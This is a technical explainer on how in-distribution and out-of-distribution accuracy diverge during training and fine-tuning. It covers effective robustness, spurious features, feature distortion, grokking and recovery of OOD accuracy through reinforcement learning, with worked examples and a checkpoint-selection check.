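An ID accuracy of 90 percent has a logit of 2.197. The formula converts this to a logit of 1.354, which corresponds to an accuracy of 79.5 percent. A checkpoint with the same ID accuracy that scores 83 percent on CIFAR-10.1 has an effective robustness of 3.5 points. The next table applies the formula to three invented checkpoints from one fine-tuning run.

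| Epoch | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 95 | 89.0 | 87.8 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 97 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 0.0 |

Andreassen and colleagues found this pattern in real runs. They fine-tuned pretrained image models on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and tested them after every epoch. Effective robustness rose, peaked in the middle of fine-tuning and then declined. Models trained from scratch never had significant effective robustness. The rise and fall appeared with different learning rates and loss functions, both when they trained the whole network and when they trained only its last layer. By the end of fine-tuning, effective robustness had vanished on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, but the same ImageNet model kept some of it on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

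A developer has a reason to go back to an earlier checkpoint only if OOD accuracy itself falls. Effective robustness falls when OOD accuracy gains less than the baseline predicts, and Andreassen and colleagues report that this happened while ID and OOD accuracy were both still rising. In the invented run, epoch 2 has the highest effective robustness but the lowest accuracy on both kinds of data, so epoch 50 is the better choice for either.

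A model can gain effective robustness while its OOD accuracy falls. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a model's answers with random guesses can put it above the line. For example, suppose a ten-class model exactly on the CIFAR-10 line has 95 percent ID accuracy and 87.8 percent OOD accuracy. Replacing half of its answers with guesses lowers these to 52.5 and 48.9 percent. The baseline predicts only 40.4 percent OOD accuracy for a model with 52.5 percent ID accuracy, so the altered model has an effective robustness of about 8.5 points.

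Mid-run checkpoints may still be useful in a group of models that vote. At its peak, one pretrained model correctly classified 10 percent of the ImageNet images that every model in the baseline got wrong. Andreassen and colleagues tried to keep the extra effective robustness to the end of training, for instance by mixing pretraining images into the fine-tuning data. Mixing them in preserved much of the model's accuracy on the pretraining task but none of the extra effective robustness.

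### Cases in which OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, re-examined Camelyon17 and separated the effect of training time from other differences between models. They started with ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network from a random start, using ten new seeds and training for every whole number of epochs from 1 to 10. This gave 1,000 classifiers.

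They plotted the classifiers from each of the ten original networks separately. The retraining seed made little difference, but as the number of epochs varied, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy in nearly every plot. The ID accuracies covered a narrow range, and some of the trends are visible only when the plots are enlarged.

To cover a wider range, they repeated the retraining with a method that produces 24 classifiers at once and penalises them for relying on the same features. The falling trend was then obvious and appeared next to a rising one, which suggests that OOD accuracy improves with ID accuracy up to a point and then declines.

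Wenzel and colleagues studied many fine-tuned models and found four patterns. Teney and colleagues later added a fifth, the falling line. The last column of the table shows what each pattern means for choosing a checkpoint.

| Shape of the plot | How Teney and colleagues explain it | Effect on the usual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | The shift is mild | It works well |
| Vertical line | Several features fit the ID data equally well, and only some work on OOD data | ID accuracy cannot separate the candidates |
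| Flat line at low OOD accuracy | The shift is too severe for learning to carry over | Every choice is poor |
| No clear trend | Several features fit, and ID accuracy varies too | The result is unreliable |
| Falling line | Training favours features that mislead on OOD data | It picks a poor candidate |

They argue that earlier studies missed the falling line because of which models the researchers chose to plot. When they kept only the classifiers trained for 10 epochs and put all ten networks in one plot, the falling lines disappeared and a vertical line remained. Many benchmarks similarly keep only the model with the highest ID accuracy from each run. In the invented five-checkpoint trajectory, this would leave only step 3200. Repeating the run with more seeds would add more points near 95 percent ID accuracy but would never show that step 400 was 12 points better on OOD data. Researchers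 who discard such checkpoints cannot count their absence as evidence for the usual rule.

Teney and colleagues also tested five other datasets, with ten seeds per training method, and recorded in-distribution and OOD accuracy at every epoch. Two datasets, WildTime-arXiv and waterbirds, showed a clear trade-off within runs. In WildTime-arXiv, a small language model sorts paper abstracts into 172 categories, and the OOD papers come from a different period. In waterbirds, the test data reverse the usual link between the type of bird and the background. On CivilComments, the toxic-comment dataset, the two scores usually peaked at different epochs with fine-tuning of the whole model, but the trade-off was minimal with training of only a final layer. On yearbook portraits and hospital readmission records, the scores mostly rose together. The portraits showed a small trade-off at the highest accuracies,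 and selecting by OOD accuracy would have gained little on the readmission records.

The waterbirds and CivilComments results need careful interpretation because the target score was worst-group accuracy. They partly repeat the finding that average accuracy is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy, which can be true even when the training and test data come from the same distribution.

These experiments show that the usual rule can fail on real data, but not how often it does. Teney and colleagues say the frequency is difficult to estimate. They chose the five extra datasets without knowing which pattern each would show, but they took them from research on OOD generalisation, which probably favours datasets on which models struggle. The Camelyon17 classifiers also differ from the checkpoints of an ordinary run, since only one layer was trained, and the clearest trade-offs involved a penalty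 that most developers don't use. The trade-off isn't a fixed property of the data either, because other methods that use extra knowledge of the task have beaten both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy reached in these experiments. Teney and colleagues do prove, for linear regression, that learning one more spurious feature can improve the ID score and worsen the OOD score.

### Cases in which the two scores move together

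The usual rule looks safe in some more recent fine-tuning runs. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained image model with seven methods, ranging from updating every weight to updating only the final layer. For the OOD tests, they used DomainNet, which has pictures of the same kinds of object in six styles, such as clip art and quick sketches. They trained on one style and tested on the others throughout the run. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy, then levelled off at a lower value. Both declined slightly after convergence, so choosing the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy would have avoided most of the decline.

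The same study had a very different result for adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause mistakes. On Caltech256, a set of everyday photographs, accuracy on unaltered images reached about 90 percent within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the altered images peaked at about 25 percent near step 400 and ended at about 10 percent. A check on clip art would therefore mislead a developer who was worried about attacks.

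*Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) tests early stopping more directly. It compares five optimizers, the procedures that use the loss to update a model's weights, on more than 20,000 models. For three image datasets, it also compares accuracy at the early-stopping point with accuracy at the last epoch.

On PACS, whose domains are photographs, art and other styles, runs that lost ID accuracy after the early-stopping point also lost OOD accuracy. Stopping early protected both scores with the SGD optimizer and made little difference with Adam. Results were similar on Office-Home and VLCS, although on VLCS further training with adaptive optimizers such as Adam was, if anything, more likely to improve OOD accuracy. These results support early stopping on ID accuracy over keeping the last checkpoint. But they compare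 only two points in each run, so they would not reveal an OOD peak that came well before the ID peak.

Their results across separately trained models give an idea of how much the usual rule can lower OOD accuracy. The table compares two groups of models trained using SGD with momentum: the ten with the highest OOD accuracy and the ten with the highest ID validation accuracy. The figures are average OOD scores in percent, and the last column is in percentage points.

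| Dataset | Top ten by OOD accuracy | Top ten by ID accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds Challenge | 78.99 | 78.99 | 0.00 |
| RotatedMNIST | 93.23 | 93.09 | 0.14 |
| DomainNet | 56.12 | 55.96 | 0.16 |
| Amazon reviews | 54.67 | 54.13 | 0.54 |
| VLCS | 98.70 | 98.15 | 0.55 |
| Office-Home | 63.52 | 62.65 | 0.87 |
| PACS | 86.90 | 85.60 | 1.30 |
| CivilComments | 56.40 | 50.09 | 6.31 |
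| TerraIncognita | 56.05 | 44.67 | 11.38 |
| ColoredMNIST | 29.80 | 10.04 | 19.76 |

Seven of the ten losses are below 1.5 points. The largest is on ColoredMNIST, which its designers built to make the usual rule fail. A digit's colour usually matches its label in the training data but usually contradicts it in the test data. The loss on TerraIncognita is harder to dismiss, because the dataset consists of real wildlife photographs and the only shift is a new camera location. These losses come from choosing among models with different training settings, so the losses among checkpoints of one run could be smaller or larger.

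Noisy training labels are one sign that in-distribution (ID) accuracy may be a poor guide to out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a spurious clue to the label. When they corrupted labels at random with a probability of 0.5, models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy among those that fitted the training set perfectly. The correlation was positive with clean labels. It was also positive, though weaker, for models that had not fully fitted the noisy labels because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or a smaller network. A developer whose model has reached 100 percent training accuracy on unreliable labels therefore has particular reason to be wary of choosing a checkpoint by ID accuracy.

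### Running the check

Since neither result can be assumed, the developer has to look at the run in question. The check needs one labelled set of shifted data and no further training:

1. Train without early stopping and save checkpoints throughout the run, including some after ID accuracy has levelled off.
2. Score every checkpoint on the ID validation set and on the shifted set.
3. Plot OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, with a separate plot for each run, and join the points in the order of training.
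4. Compute the rank correlation between the two scores, and the selection regret of the usual rule.

The shifted set should resemble the expected use as closely as possible. Miller and colleagues found that when ID and OOD accuracy follow a line under one shift, they often do under similar shifts, so an imperfect match can still be informative. The score should be the one the developer cares about. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compared the checkpoints of one model by perplexity, which is e to the power of the NLL. On ID data, lower perplexity went with better predictions (r = −0.94). On OOD data, the checkpoint with the highest accuracy had one of the worst perplexities, because overconfidence raises perplexity even when accuracy stays high.

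Plotting each run separately matters because pooling runs can reverse a trend. Suppose that in one run ID accuracy rises from 90 to 92 percent while OOD accuracy falls from 70 to 68, and in another ID accuracy rises from 94 to 96 while OOD accuracy falls from 80 to 78. Together the four points show a strong positive correlation, yet in both runs the checkpoint with higher ID accuracy has lower OOD accuracy.

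Spearman's rank correlation measures how far the two scores put the checkpoints in the same order. Without ties it is

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of checkpoints and d is the difference between a checkpoint's ranks on the two scores. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are opposite. For the five-checkpoint trajectory the squared differences add up to 34, so r = 1 − 204/120 = −0.7. The regret is 12 points, and both numbers give the same warning.

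They can also disagree. In the other invented trajectory, where ID accuracy levelled off at 95 percent and OOD accuracy kept rising, the rank correlation is about 0.89 (with tied checkpoints sharing a rank), but a developer who breaks ties by taking the earliest checkpoint still loses 7 points of OOD accuracy. Conversely, if the late checkpoints all have nearly the same OOD accuracy, their order is mostly chance, and choosing among them by ID accuracy loses almost nothing even when the rank correlation is near zero.

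Early checkpoints can also inflate the correlation. For example, ID accuracy might rise steadily over 20 checkpoints while OOD accuracy rises over the first ten, jumps at the eleventh, and then declines, though it stays above all of the first ten. The rank correlation over the whole run is 0.75, but over the last ten checkpoints it is −1, and the usual rule picks the worst of those ten. It is therefore best to recompute the correlation for the later part of the run and to base the decision on regret.

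One training run is not enough to check whether in-distribution accuracy is a good guide. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports an example from world models, which are networks that learn to predict the results of an agent's actions. In five of eight runs with identical code but different seeds, the agent's reward fell sharply while validation loss kept improving. With one seed, the reward collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another. An earlier version of the paper reported a correlation from a single run, but it did not hold in the other runs.

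A selection rule with a good average can still do badly in individual runs. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* tested a rule that tolerates a small loss of ID accuracy. Over 540 runs, its average target accuracy was slightly higher than the usual rule's, but in 76 of those runs its accuracy was at least one point lower. The usual rule can also do badly in some runs despite a good average, so the developer should look at the largest regret among the runs as well as the mean.

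Measured regret tends to be too high, because the checkpoint with the best OOD score usually owes part of that score to chance. On 1,000 shifted examples, an accuracy of 75 percent has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a regret of 1 point is weak evidence against choosing by ID accuracy. If the regret stays that small in several runs, the developer can reasonably keep choosing that way for this kind of shift. A regret of 5 or 10 points that recurs across seeds is a good reason to collect a validation set that represents the target.

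## Why in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy move apart

When the usual rule loses several points of accuracy, a developer still has to decide where in the run to look for a better checkpoint. The best one may come early, before the model relies on a spurious feature, or late, after it has learned something that also works on the target data. A regression model with two features, which can be solved by hand, can produce either pattern.

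### Two features learned at different speeds

The model predicts a number y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The features are uncorrelated with mean zero, and feature i has variance λ_i. Training minimises half the mean squared error and starts with both weights at zero. It follows gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. If w_i* is the weight that best fits the training data, then

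dw_i/dt = λ_i(w_i* − w_i), which gives w_i(t) = w_i*(1 − e^(−λ_i t)).

The model learns a high-variance feature faster because a wrong weight on it causes larger errors, and so a larger gradient.

Feature 2 is spurious. Its best weight is 0.5 in the training data and −0.5 in the target data. Feature 1 has the same best weight in both, and the variances don't change either. The excess risk, which is the mean squared error above the unavoidable minimum, is

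λ₁(w₁ − b₁)² + λ₂(w₂ − b₂)²,

where b₁ and b₂ are the best weights for the data on which we measure it. The table follows two runs. The early-peak run has λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0.1 and w₁* = 1. The recovery run has λ₁ = 0.1, λ₂ = 1 and w₁* = 3. Lower risk is better.

| Time t | Early peak: ID risk | Early peak: target risk | Recovery: ID risk | Recovery: target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.025 | 1.025 | 1.150 | 1.150 |
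| 1 | 0.156 | 0.165 | 0.771 | 1.403 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.053 | 0.608 | 1.473 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.042 | 0.495 | 1.445 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.067 | 0.122 | 1.122 |
| 30 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| limit | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 1.000 |

In the early-peak run, the weight on feature 1 has covered 95 percent of its path by t = 3, while the weight on the spurious feature has covered only 26 percent. From then on, training mostly increases the weight on the spurious feature, and the target risk more than doubles. In the recovery run, the model learns the spurious feature first. The target risk rises until about t = 2, then falls as the model slowly learns feature 1, and drops below its starting value at about t = 9.

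The order in which the model learns the features determines the shape of the target curve. ID risk falls throughout both runs, so a developer who watches only ID data cannot tell them apart.

The sizes of the features matter too, because they determine whether the recovery is worth waiting for. Over the whole run, the target risk changes by

0.75λ₂ − λ₁(w₁*)².

The first term is the harm from the spurious feature, and the second is the gain from feature 1. In the recovery run, the difference is 0.75 − 0.9 = −0.15, a small improvement. If w₁* had been 1 instead of 3, the difference would have been +0.65, and every later checkpoint would have been worse on the target than the untrained model.

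Neither pattern appears if the shift changes only the variances. Both weights then move steadily towards values that are also right for the target, so the target risk falls throughout training. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) proves a related result for a richer model, linear regression on top of a fixed random layer. Under covariate shift, the ID and OOD errors of sufficiently large models lie on a straight line with a non-negative slope as model size varies. In these simple settings, the two errors move in opposite directions only when the link between a feature and the label changes.

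### How large the change has to be

The spurious feature in the two-feature model reverses its meaning, which is an extreme change. The theorem of Teney and colleagues shows that a feature can do harm merely by becoming less reliable. They assume that the data arise as follows:

- y = γ · x_inv + noise, with the same γ in ID and OOD data
- each spurious feature = y + α × noise, with a different α in ID and OOD data

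The noise terms are independent and symmetric around zero. A linear regression that uses some of these features is fitted to ID data, then refitted with one more spurious feature. According to the theorem, the ID risk falls, and the OOD risk rises if α² for the new feature differs enough between ID and OOD data. The theorem also assumes that every feature has a non-zero coefficient, since otherwise the feature would have no effect.

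The proof splits the change in OOD risk into three terms. One is always positive and grows with the square of the difference in α², so it outweighs the other two once the difference is large enough. That threshold depends on the OOD data and the features already in the model, so a developer can't look up a fixed value.

Suppose y and the noise both have variance 1, and the spurious feature is the model's only input. With α = 0.5 in the training data, the best weight is 1/(1 + α²) = 0.8, and adding the feature lowers the ID risk from 1 to 0.2. With the same weight, the risk in the target data is 0.68 if α is 1 there and 2.6 if α is 2. The feature makes predictions worse once α exceeds about 1.22. It still rises with y, but the model gives it more weight than its noise in the target data justifies.

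The theorem compares fully fitted models with different sets of features and does not involve training time. It accounts for an early peak only if training adds the harmful features late, so we need to know when real networks learn them.

### When real networks learn spurious features

In both theory and experiments, networks often learn the spurious feature before the core feature, the one that determines the label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves this for the start of training, in a regime where a network behaves almost like a linear model. The proof assumes that the spurious feature is stronger than the core feature, even after its strength is reduced to account for how often it contradicts the label. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that networks learn the core feature more slowly when the spurious one is simpler or more strongly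 correlated with the label. It also found that the two phases of learning can overlap, so a training run may not have a clear turning point.

Experimental results differ on whether networks keep the spurious feature afterwards. In *Complexity Matters*, networks kept it even after they had fully learned the core feature. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), SGD and Adam both learned the spurious feature early. SGD kept it while gradually learning some of the core feature, whereas Adam quickly dropped it in favour of the core feature. In the two-feature model, the weight on the spurious feature stays at 0.5 and the target risk levels off at 1. If the model could drop that feature, the risk would eventually recover to a much lower level.

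A network can also learn the spurious feature after features that transfer. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, trained small networks to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. One coloured pixel in the corner of each training image always indicated the label, and the OOD images lacked it. In many runs of a convolutional network, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together for hundreds of steps before a lasting gap opened. These networks apparently learned something about the digits' shapes before they relied on the pixel. That fits the early-peak run, since a single pixel accounts for very little of the variation between images.

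With other seeds, some runs developed the gap almost at once, and some never developed a lasting one. The number of training steps did not help predict when the gap would open. Monin then fitted a logistic regression to statistics from the preceding 100 training steps, such as the loss, the gradient size and the model's confidence. On new runs, it predicted whether a gap would open within the next 200 steps with 71 to 74 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 58 percent on a different architecture.

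Two side effects of the same fine-tuning can appear at different stages of training. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained language models on reckless medical advice, broad misalignment appeared early. Some models also became less truthful on TruthfulQA, but only late in training, and their acceptable checkpoints had 88.1 percent of the learning on average. A checkpoint saved before a model becomes less truthful can therefore already be broadly misaligned.

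### Feature distortion in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a pretrained model brings another source of OOD error, which doesn't need a spurious feature. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, call it feature distortion. They divide a network into a feature extractor, which turns the input into useful features, and a head, the last layer, which turns the features into an answer. Linear probing trains only a new head. Full fine-tuning trains everything, and the distortion happens in four steps:

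1. The new head starts with random or zero weights, so the first predictions are poor and the gradient changes both the head and the feature extractor.
2. The feature extractor changes only along input directions that occur in the training data. A direction that no training example contains adds nothing to the gradient.
3. The head and the altered features come to fit the training data together.
4. An OOD input may extend in the other directions, where the features are still as pretraining left them. The new head does not match these old features, so the prediction is wrong.

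For example, suppose the right answer is y = x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has produced the perfect feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The head multiplies this feature by v. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always zero. Linear probing finds v = 1, which is right for every input. Full fine-tuning starts from v = 0 and changes v and b₁ together, while b₂ stays at 1. Gradient flow keeps b₁² − v² constant, here at 1, and training ends when v · b₁ = 1. This gives b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79, so the final model predicts x₁ + 0.79x₂. It fits the fine-tuning data exactly but misses 21 percent of the contribution of x₂ when x₂ is not zero.

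During this run, v climbs from 0 to 0.79 and never reaches 1. The OOD error falls throughout, so the last checkpoint is the best of the run, but it is still worse than linear probing. This kind of distortion limits how good any checkpoint can be, but it doesn't by itself make OOD accuracy peak early.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks trained by gradient flow on squared error. The fine-tuned model's OOD error stays above a positive bound throughout training if the pretrained features are close to ideal, the head starts far from its best value, and the OOD inputs extend in directions absent from the training data. The result excludes special cases in which the features and the training data line up exactly. If the pretrained features are poor, the bound can be negative, which makes it uninformative.

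Their experiments on real networks agree with the theory. Across ten distribution shifts, fine-tuning averaged 59.3 percent OOD accuracy when they chose the checkpoint and learning rate by ID accuracy. Choosing both by accuracy on the OOD test data raised this only to 61.3 percent, almost 6 points below the 67.1 percent that linear probing reached. On most of these shifts, a developer would have gained more by changing the training method than by choosing a better checkpoint.

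Linear probing also lost its advantage in two cases, both consistent with the theory. On new photographs that closely resembled the training set, fine-tuning scored 92.3 percent and linear probing 82.7 percent. When the pretrained features were worse, fine-tuning scored 71 percent on OOD images of animals and linear probing 66 percent.

Measurements of the features give the theory weaker support. On the same set of animal images, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The theory predicts that ID features will move farther, but in its idealised form the features stay fixed in the directions that training never covers. In the real network, the OOD features moved almost 90 percent as far as the ID features.

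Kumar and colleagues got better evidence about the cause by changing the training procedure. They first trained the head alone and then fine-tuned the whole network, so that fine-tuning began with a good head. The features moved roughly 17 to 19 times less than in ordinary fine-tuning. Average OOD accuracy rose to 68.9 percent, and average ID accuracy rose slightly, from 85.1 to 85.7 percent. Feature distortion may not explain the whole gap, since a better starting head could help in other ways.

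### Competition between memorising and general solutions

Sometimes a network fits its training data almost perfectly and only much later does well on held-out data. This late generalisation, or grokking, is usually studied on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to competition between two circuits, or parts of the network: one memorises the training examples, and the other computes the answer using the general rule.

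Their explanation has three parts. A memorising circuit and a general circuit both fit the training data, but only the general one works on new data. The network learns the memorising circuit faster. The general circuit is more efficient, meaning it gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay, a common addition to the loss, penalises large weights, so once the network has memorised the data, it can lower its total loss further by strengthening the general circuit and shrinking the memorising one.

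Here the slower solution replaces the faster one, so performance on new data can eventually become perfect. In the two-feature model, by contrast, learning one feature never displaces the other.

To test whether the three ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues built a simulation with two fixed lookup tables and trained only the strength of each. The simulation generalised late, but when they made the general table less efficient, test loss never fell. When the network could learn both tables equally fast, the delay disappeared. The three ingredients can therefore produce late generalisation, though the simulation doesn't establish that they cause it in real networks.

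The theory also predicts that memorising is the more efficient solution below some critical number of examples, because a memorising circuit needs larger weights as it stores more examples, whereas a general rule doesn't. Varma and colleagues took small transformers that had learned modular addition perfectly and continued training them on part of the data. With few enough examples, test accuracy fell from 100 percent to almost zero, and the drop came at the same dataset size whatever the strength of weight decay. The prediction was surprising, so its success is strong evidence for the theory in this setting.

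Song and Ye (2026) tested the role of speed more directly in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* They reasoned that the delay should begin at the model size where memorising becomes faster than finding the rule. They timed the two separately, using data with random labels for memorisation. Across ten versions of modular division, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, but the delay began in models about 32 percent smaller than predicted. Song and Ye note that some memorising may have happened while they were timing generalisation, so the two measurements are not fully separate.

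The evidence on weight decay is more mixed. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width generalised at similar weight sizes, as an explanation based on shrinking weights would predict. But *When Data Falls Short* (2025) observed late generalisation without weight decay while the weights were growing, and *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) concludes from similar results that late generalisation does not require shrinking weights. Varma and colleagues considered reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation, and suggested that gradient descent itself may also favour efficient circuits.

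Circuits may compete even without a difference in efficiency. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) studies a one-layer model in which each circuit learns more slowly once the other has reduced the loss. Their relative learning speeds determine which solution the network learns.

Longer training does not always favour the general solution either. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes models that first generalise to new tasks but, after long enough training, behave more like memorisers. A developer who knows that a model can learn both solutions still has to find out which one dominates at a given checkpoint.

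Most of these experiments test on held-out examples of the same arithmetic, so they concern ID accuracy. The theory applies to a distribution shift only if the general solution also works on the target data and the faster one does not. For large models this is still an inference. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, suggest that shallow and general circuits compete for limited capacity in language models, but their evidence is the models' answers. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found cases in which a network generalised late without forming the expected general circuit, so behaviour can be a misleading guide to which circuits a model has formed.

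### When loss and accuracy both rise

Sometimes the curves move apart because they show different metrics. Developers often track validation loss on ID data and accuracy on OOD data. Loss and accuracy can rise together on a single dataset, so a rise in both ID loss and OOD accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model is getting worse on ID data and better on OOD data.

Suppose an early checkpoint gets 70 of 100 examples right and gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 in each of them. In the other 30, it gives the correct class 0.3. Its mean NLL is

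−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61.

A later checkpoint gets 80 right with a probability of 0.99, but gives the correct class only 0.001 in the other 20. Its mean NLL is

−(0.8 ln 0.99 + 0.2 ln 0.001) ≈ 1.39.

Accuracy has risen by 10 points, but the loss has more than doubled. The 20 mistakes account for over 99 percent of the later loss, because the logarithm makes the loss very large when a confident answer is wrong. Each mistake lowers accuracy by the same amount, however confident the answer was.

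The later checkpoint's higher loss came from overconfidence, and if there are only two classes, the developer can correct most of this without retraining. Dividing the log-odds of every prediction by 5 makes the predictions less confident but leaves all 100 decisions unchanged. The later checkpoint, which was already more accurate than the early one, then has the lower loss too, at about 0.59.

In recent fine-tuning runs, loss and classification scores also diverged on ordinary ID validation data. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026) trained a language model to detect stigma about stuttering in Turkish texts. Average validation loss was lowest at epoch 4, but macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results, was highest at epoch 15. *Switchcraft* (2026) trained a small model to choose among larger ones, and a similar score kept improving slightly while validation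 loss rose. This pattern held on average over 20 seeds. Apicella and colleagues note that earlier work traced such cases to a few examples with extremely large losses.

These runs involved no distribution shift, yet stopping at the lowest loss would have meant stopping before the classification score peaked. A developer should therefore plot the same measure on the ID and OOD data to find out whether a shift is responsible. If ID and OOD accuracy rise together while both losses rise, the likely cause is overconfidence.

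## Deciding whether to stop early or train on

A developer has to set the length of a run before knowing how accuracy on the target data will change during training. Stopping when ID accuracy levels off saves computing time but can miss a better checkpoint. In some recent experiments with language models, OOD accuracy peaks early and falls while ID accuracy is still rising. In others, OOD accuracy falls first, then climbs well above its starting level and keeps climbing after ID accuracy has almost stopped improving.

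### OOD forgetting in a card game

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen-2.5-7B, on a game in which the player combines four cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in the training data but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. With the cards 1, 3, king and 6, for example, 10 × 3 − 6 ÷ 1 works under the training rule and 6 × (13 − 1) ÷ 3 under the test rule.

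Llama had learned the output format by about checkpoint 50. Its OOD accuracy kept rising until checkpoint 140, when it reached 17.5 percent, and then declined, even though ID accuracy and ID test loss both kept improving. Jin and colleagues call this OOD forgetting. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which performance on held-out ID data also gets worse.

A companion study, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), measures the decline. By the end of SFT, Llama's OOD accuracy had fallen from 17.5 to 9.0 percent and Qwen's from 19.7 to 17.1 percent. Further training with reinforcement learning raised them to 15.4 and 19.7 percent. The two studies share a first author and the card game, so the companion study is not an independent replication.

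The OOD test has only 234 hands. Llama's correct answers dropped from 41 to 21, which is unlikely to be chance, but Qwen's dropped from 46 to 40, which could easily be noise. The exact position of Llama's peak is also uncertain, because it solved 41 hands at checkpoint 140 and 40 at checkpoint 100.

The researchers found the peak by looking at OOD scores, which is oracle selection. The ID curves don't show it. OOD loss would also have been a poor guide, because it was already rising from checkpoint 50, when OOD accuracy was 12.4 percent. According to Jin and colleagues, the model increasingly read a king as 10, which made the loss on those hands very large. Meanwhile, its arithmetic improved, so it solved more of the hands it read correctly.

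Stopping at the OOD peak would have meant much lower ID accuracy. In one card-game run, OOD accuracy fell from 16.2 percent at checkpoint 100 to 4.7 percent at checkpoint 1200, while ID accuracy rose from 24.8 to 76.1 percent. By the mixture formula, the earlier checkpoint is the better choice only if more than about 82 percent of the inputs are OOD.

The peak does not always come early, either. Jin and colleagues also trained both models on two other tasks. One was navigation from text instructions, with compass directions in training and left and right in the OOD test. In the other, the models trained on finding the rank of a matrix, and the OOD test was computing determinants. In these four runs, the best OOD checkpoint came between 36 and 95 percent of the way to the checkpoint where reinforcement learning began.

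### A more realistic test

The card game is artificial, so Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned models on Open-R1, a public project that reproduces the training of a reasoning model, then trained them with reinforcement learning on maths problems. They measured OOD performance as the average score on six benchmarks covering science, general knowledge, instruction following, safety and truthfulness.

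For Qwen-2.5-7B, this average was 55.26 at its highest, 51.11 at the end of SFT and 54.64 after reinforcement learning. The highest figure is from before any fine-tuning, since the scores behind it match those listed for the base model. The average therefore never rose above its starting value, whereas in the card game performance rose and then fell. SFT lowered the average mainly through instruction following (from 61.4 to 52.1) and truthfulness (from 67.0 to 59.5). Choosing the peak here would mean not fine-tuning at all, which might not have been a bad choice, since the average maths score rose only from 59.7 to 62.5.

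### Recovery through reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Many hands in the card game have several solutions, and any correct formula earns a reward. SFT, by contrast, penalises a correct formula if it differs from the one in the training data.

Whether this stage restored OOD accuracy depended on which SFT checkpoint it started from. The table shows some of the results for Qwen on the card game, in percent, with the change in percentage points.

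| SFT checkpoint | ID accuracy before | OOD accuracy before | OOD accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 | −3.0 |
| 300 | 32.1 | 17.5 | 13.3 | −4.3 |
| 500 | 32.1 | 15.4 | 18.4 | +3.0 |
| 800 | 46.6 | 14.1 | 19.7 | +5.6 |
| 1100 | 57.3 | 13.7 | 16.2 | +2.6 |
| 1300 | 60.7 | 18.0 | 8.6 | −9.4 |
| 1600 | 67.5 | 12.8 | 9.8 | −3.0 |

Reinforcement learning raised out-of-distribution accuracy when it started from any tested checkpoint between 400 and 1100, and lowered it when it started from any other tested checkpoint. For Llama, with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, it raised accuracy from checkpoints between 420 and 1200.

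Jin and colleagues attribute these limits to the rewards. If nearly all of a model's attempts fail, or nearly all succeed, the rewards differ too little to guide training well. They estimate from the Llama runs that the method needs an ID accuracy of roughly 40 to 80 percent. The Qwen results don't fit that estimate well. Checkpoints 300 and 500 had the same ID accuracy but opposite outcomes, and the method failed at every checkpoint with an ID accuracy between 60 and 68 percent.

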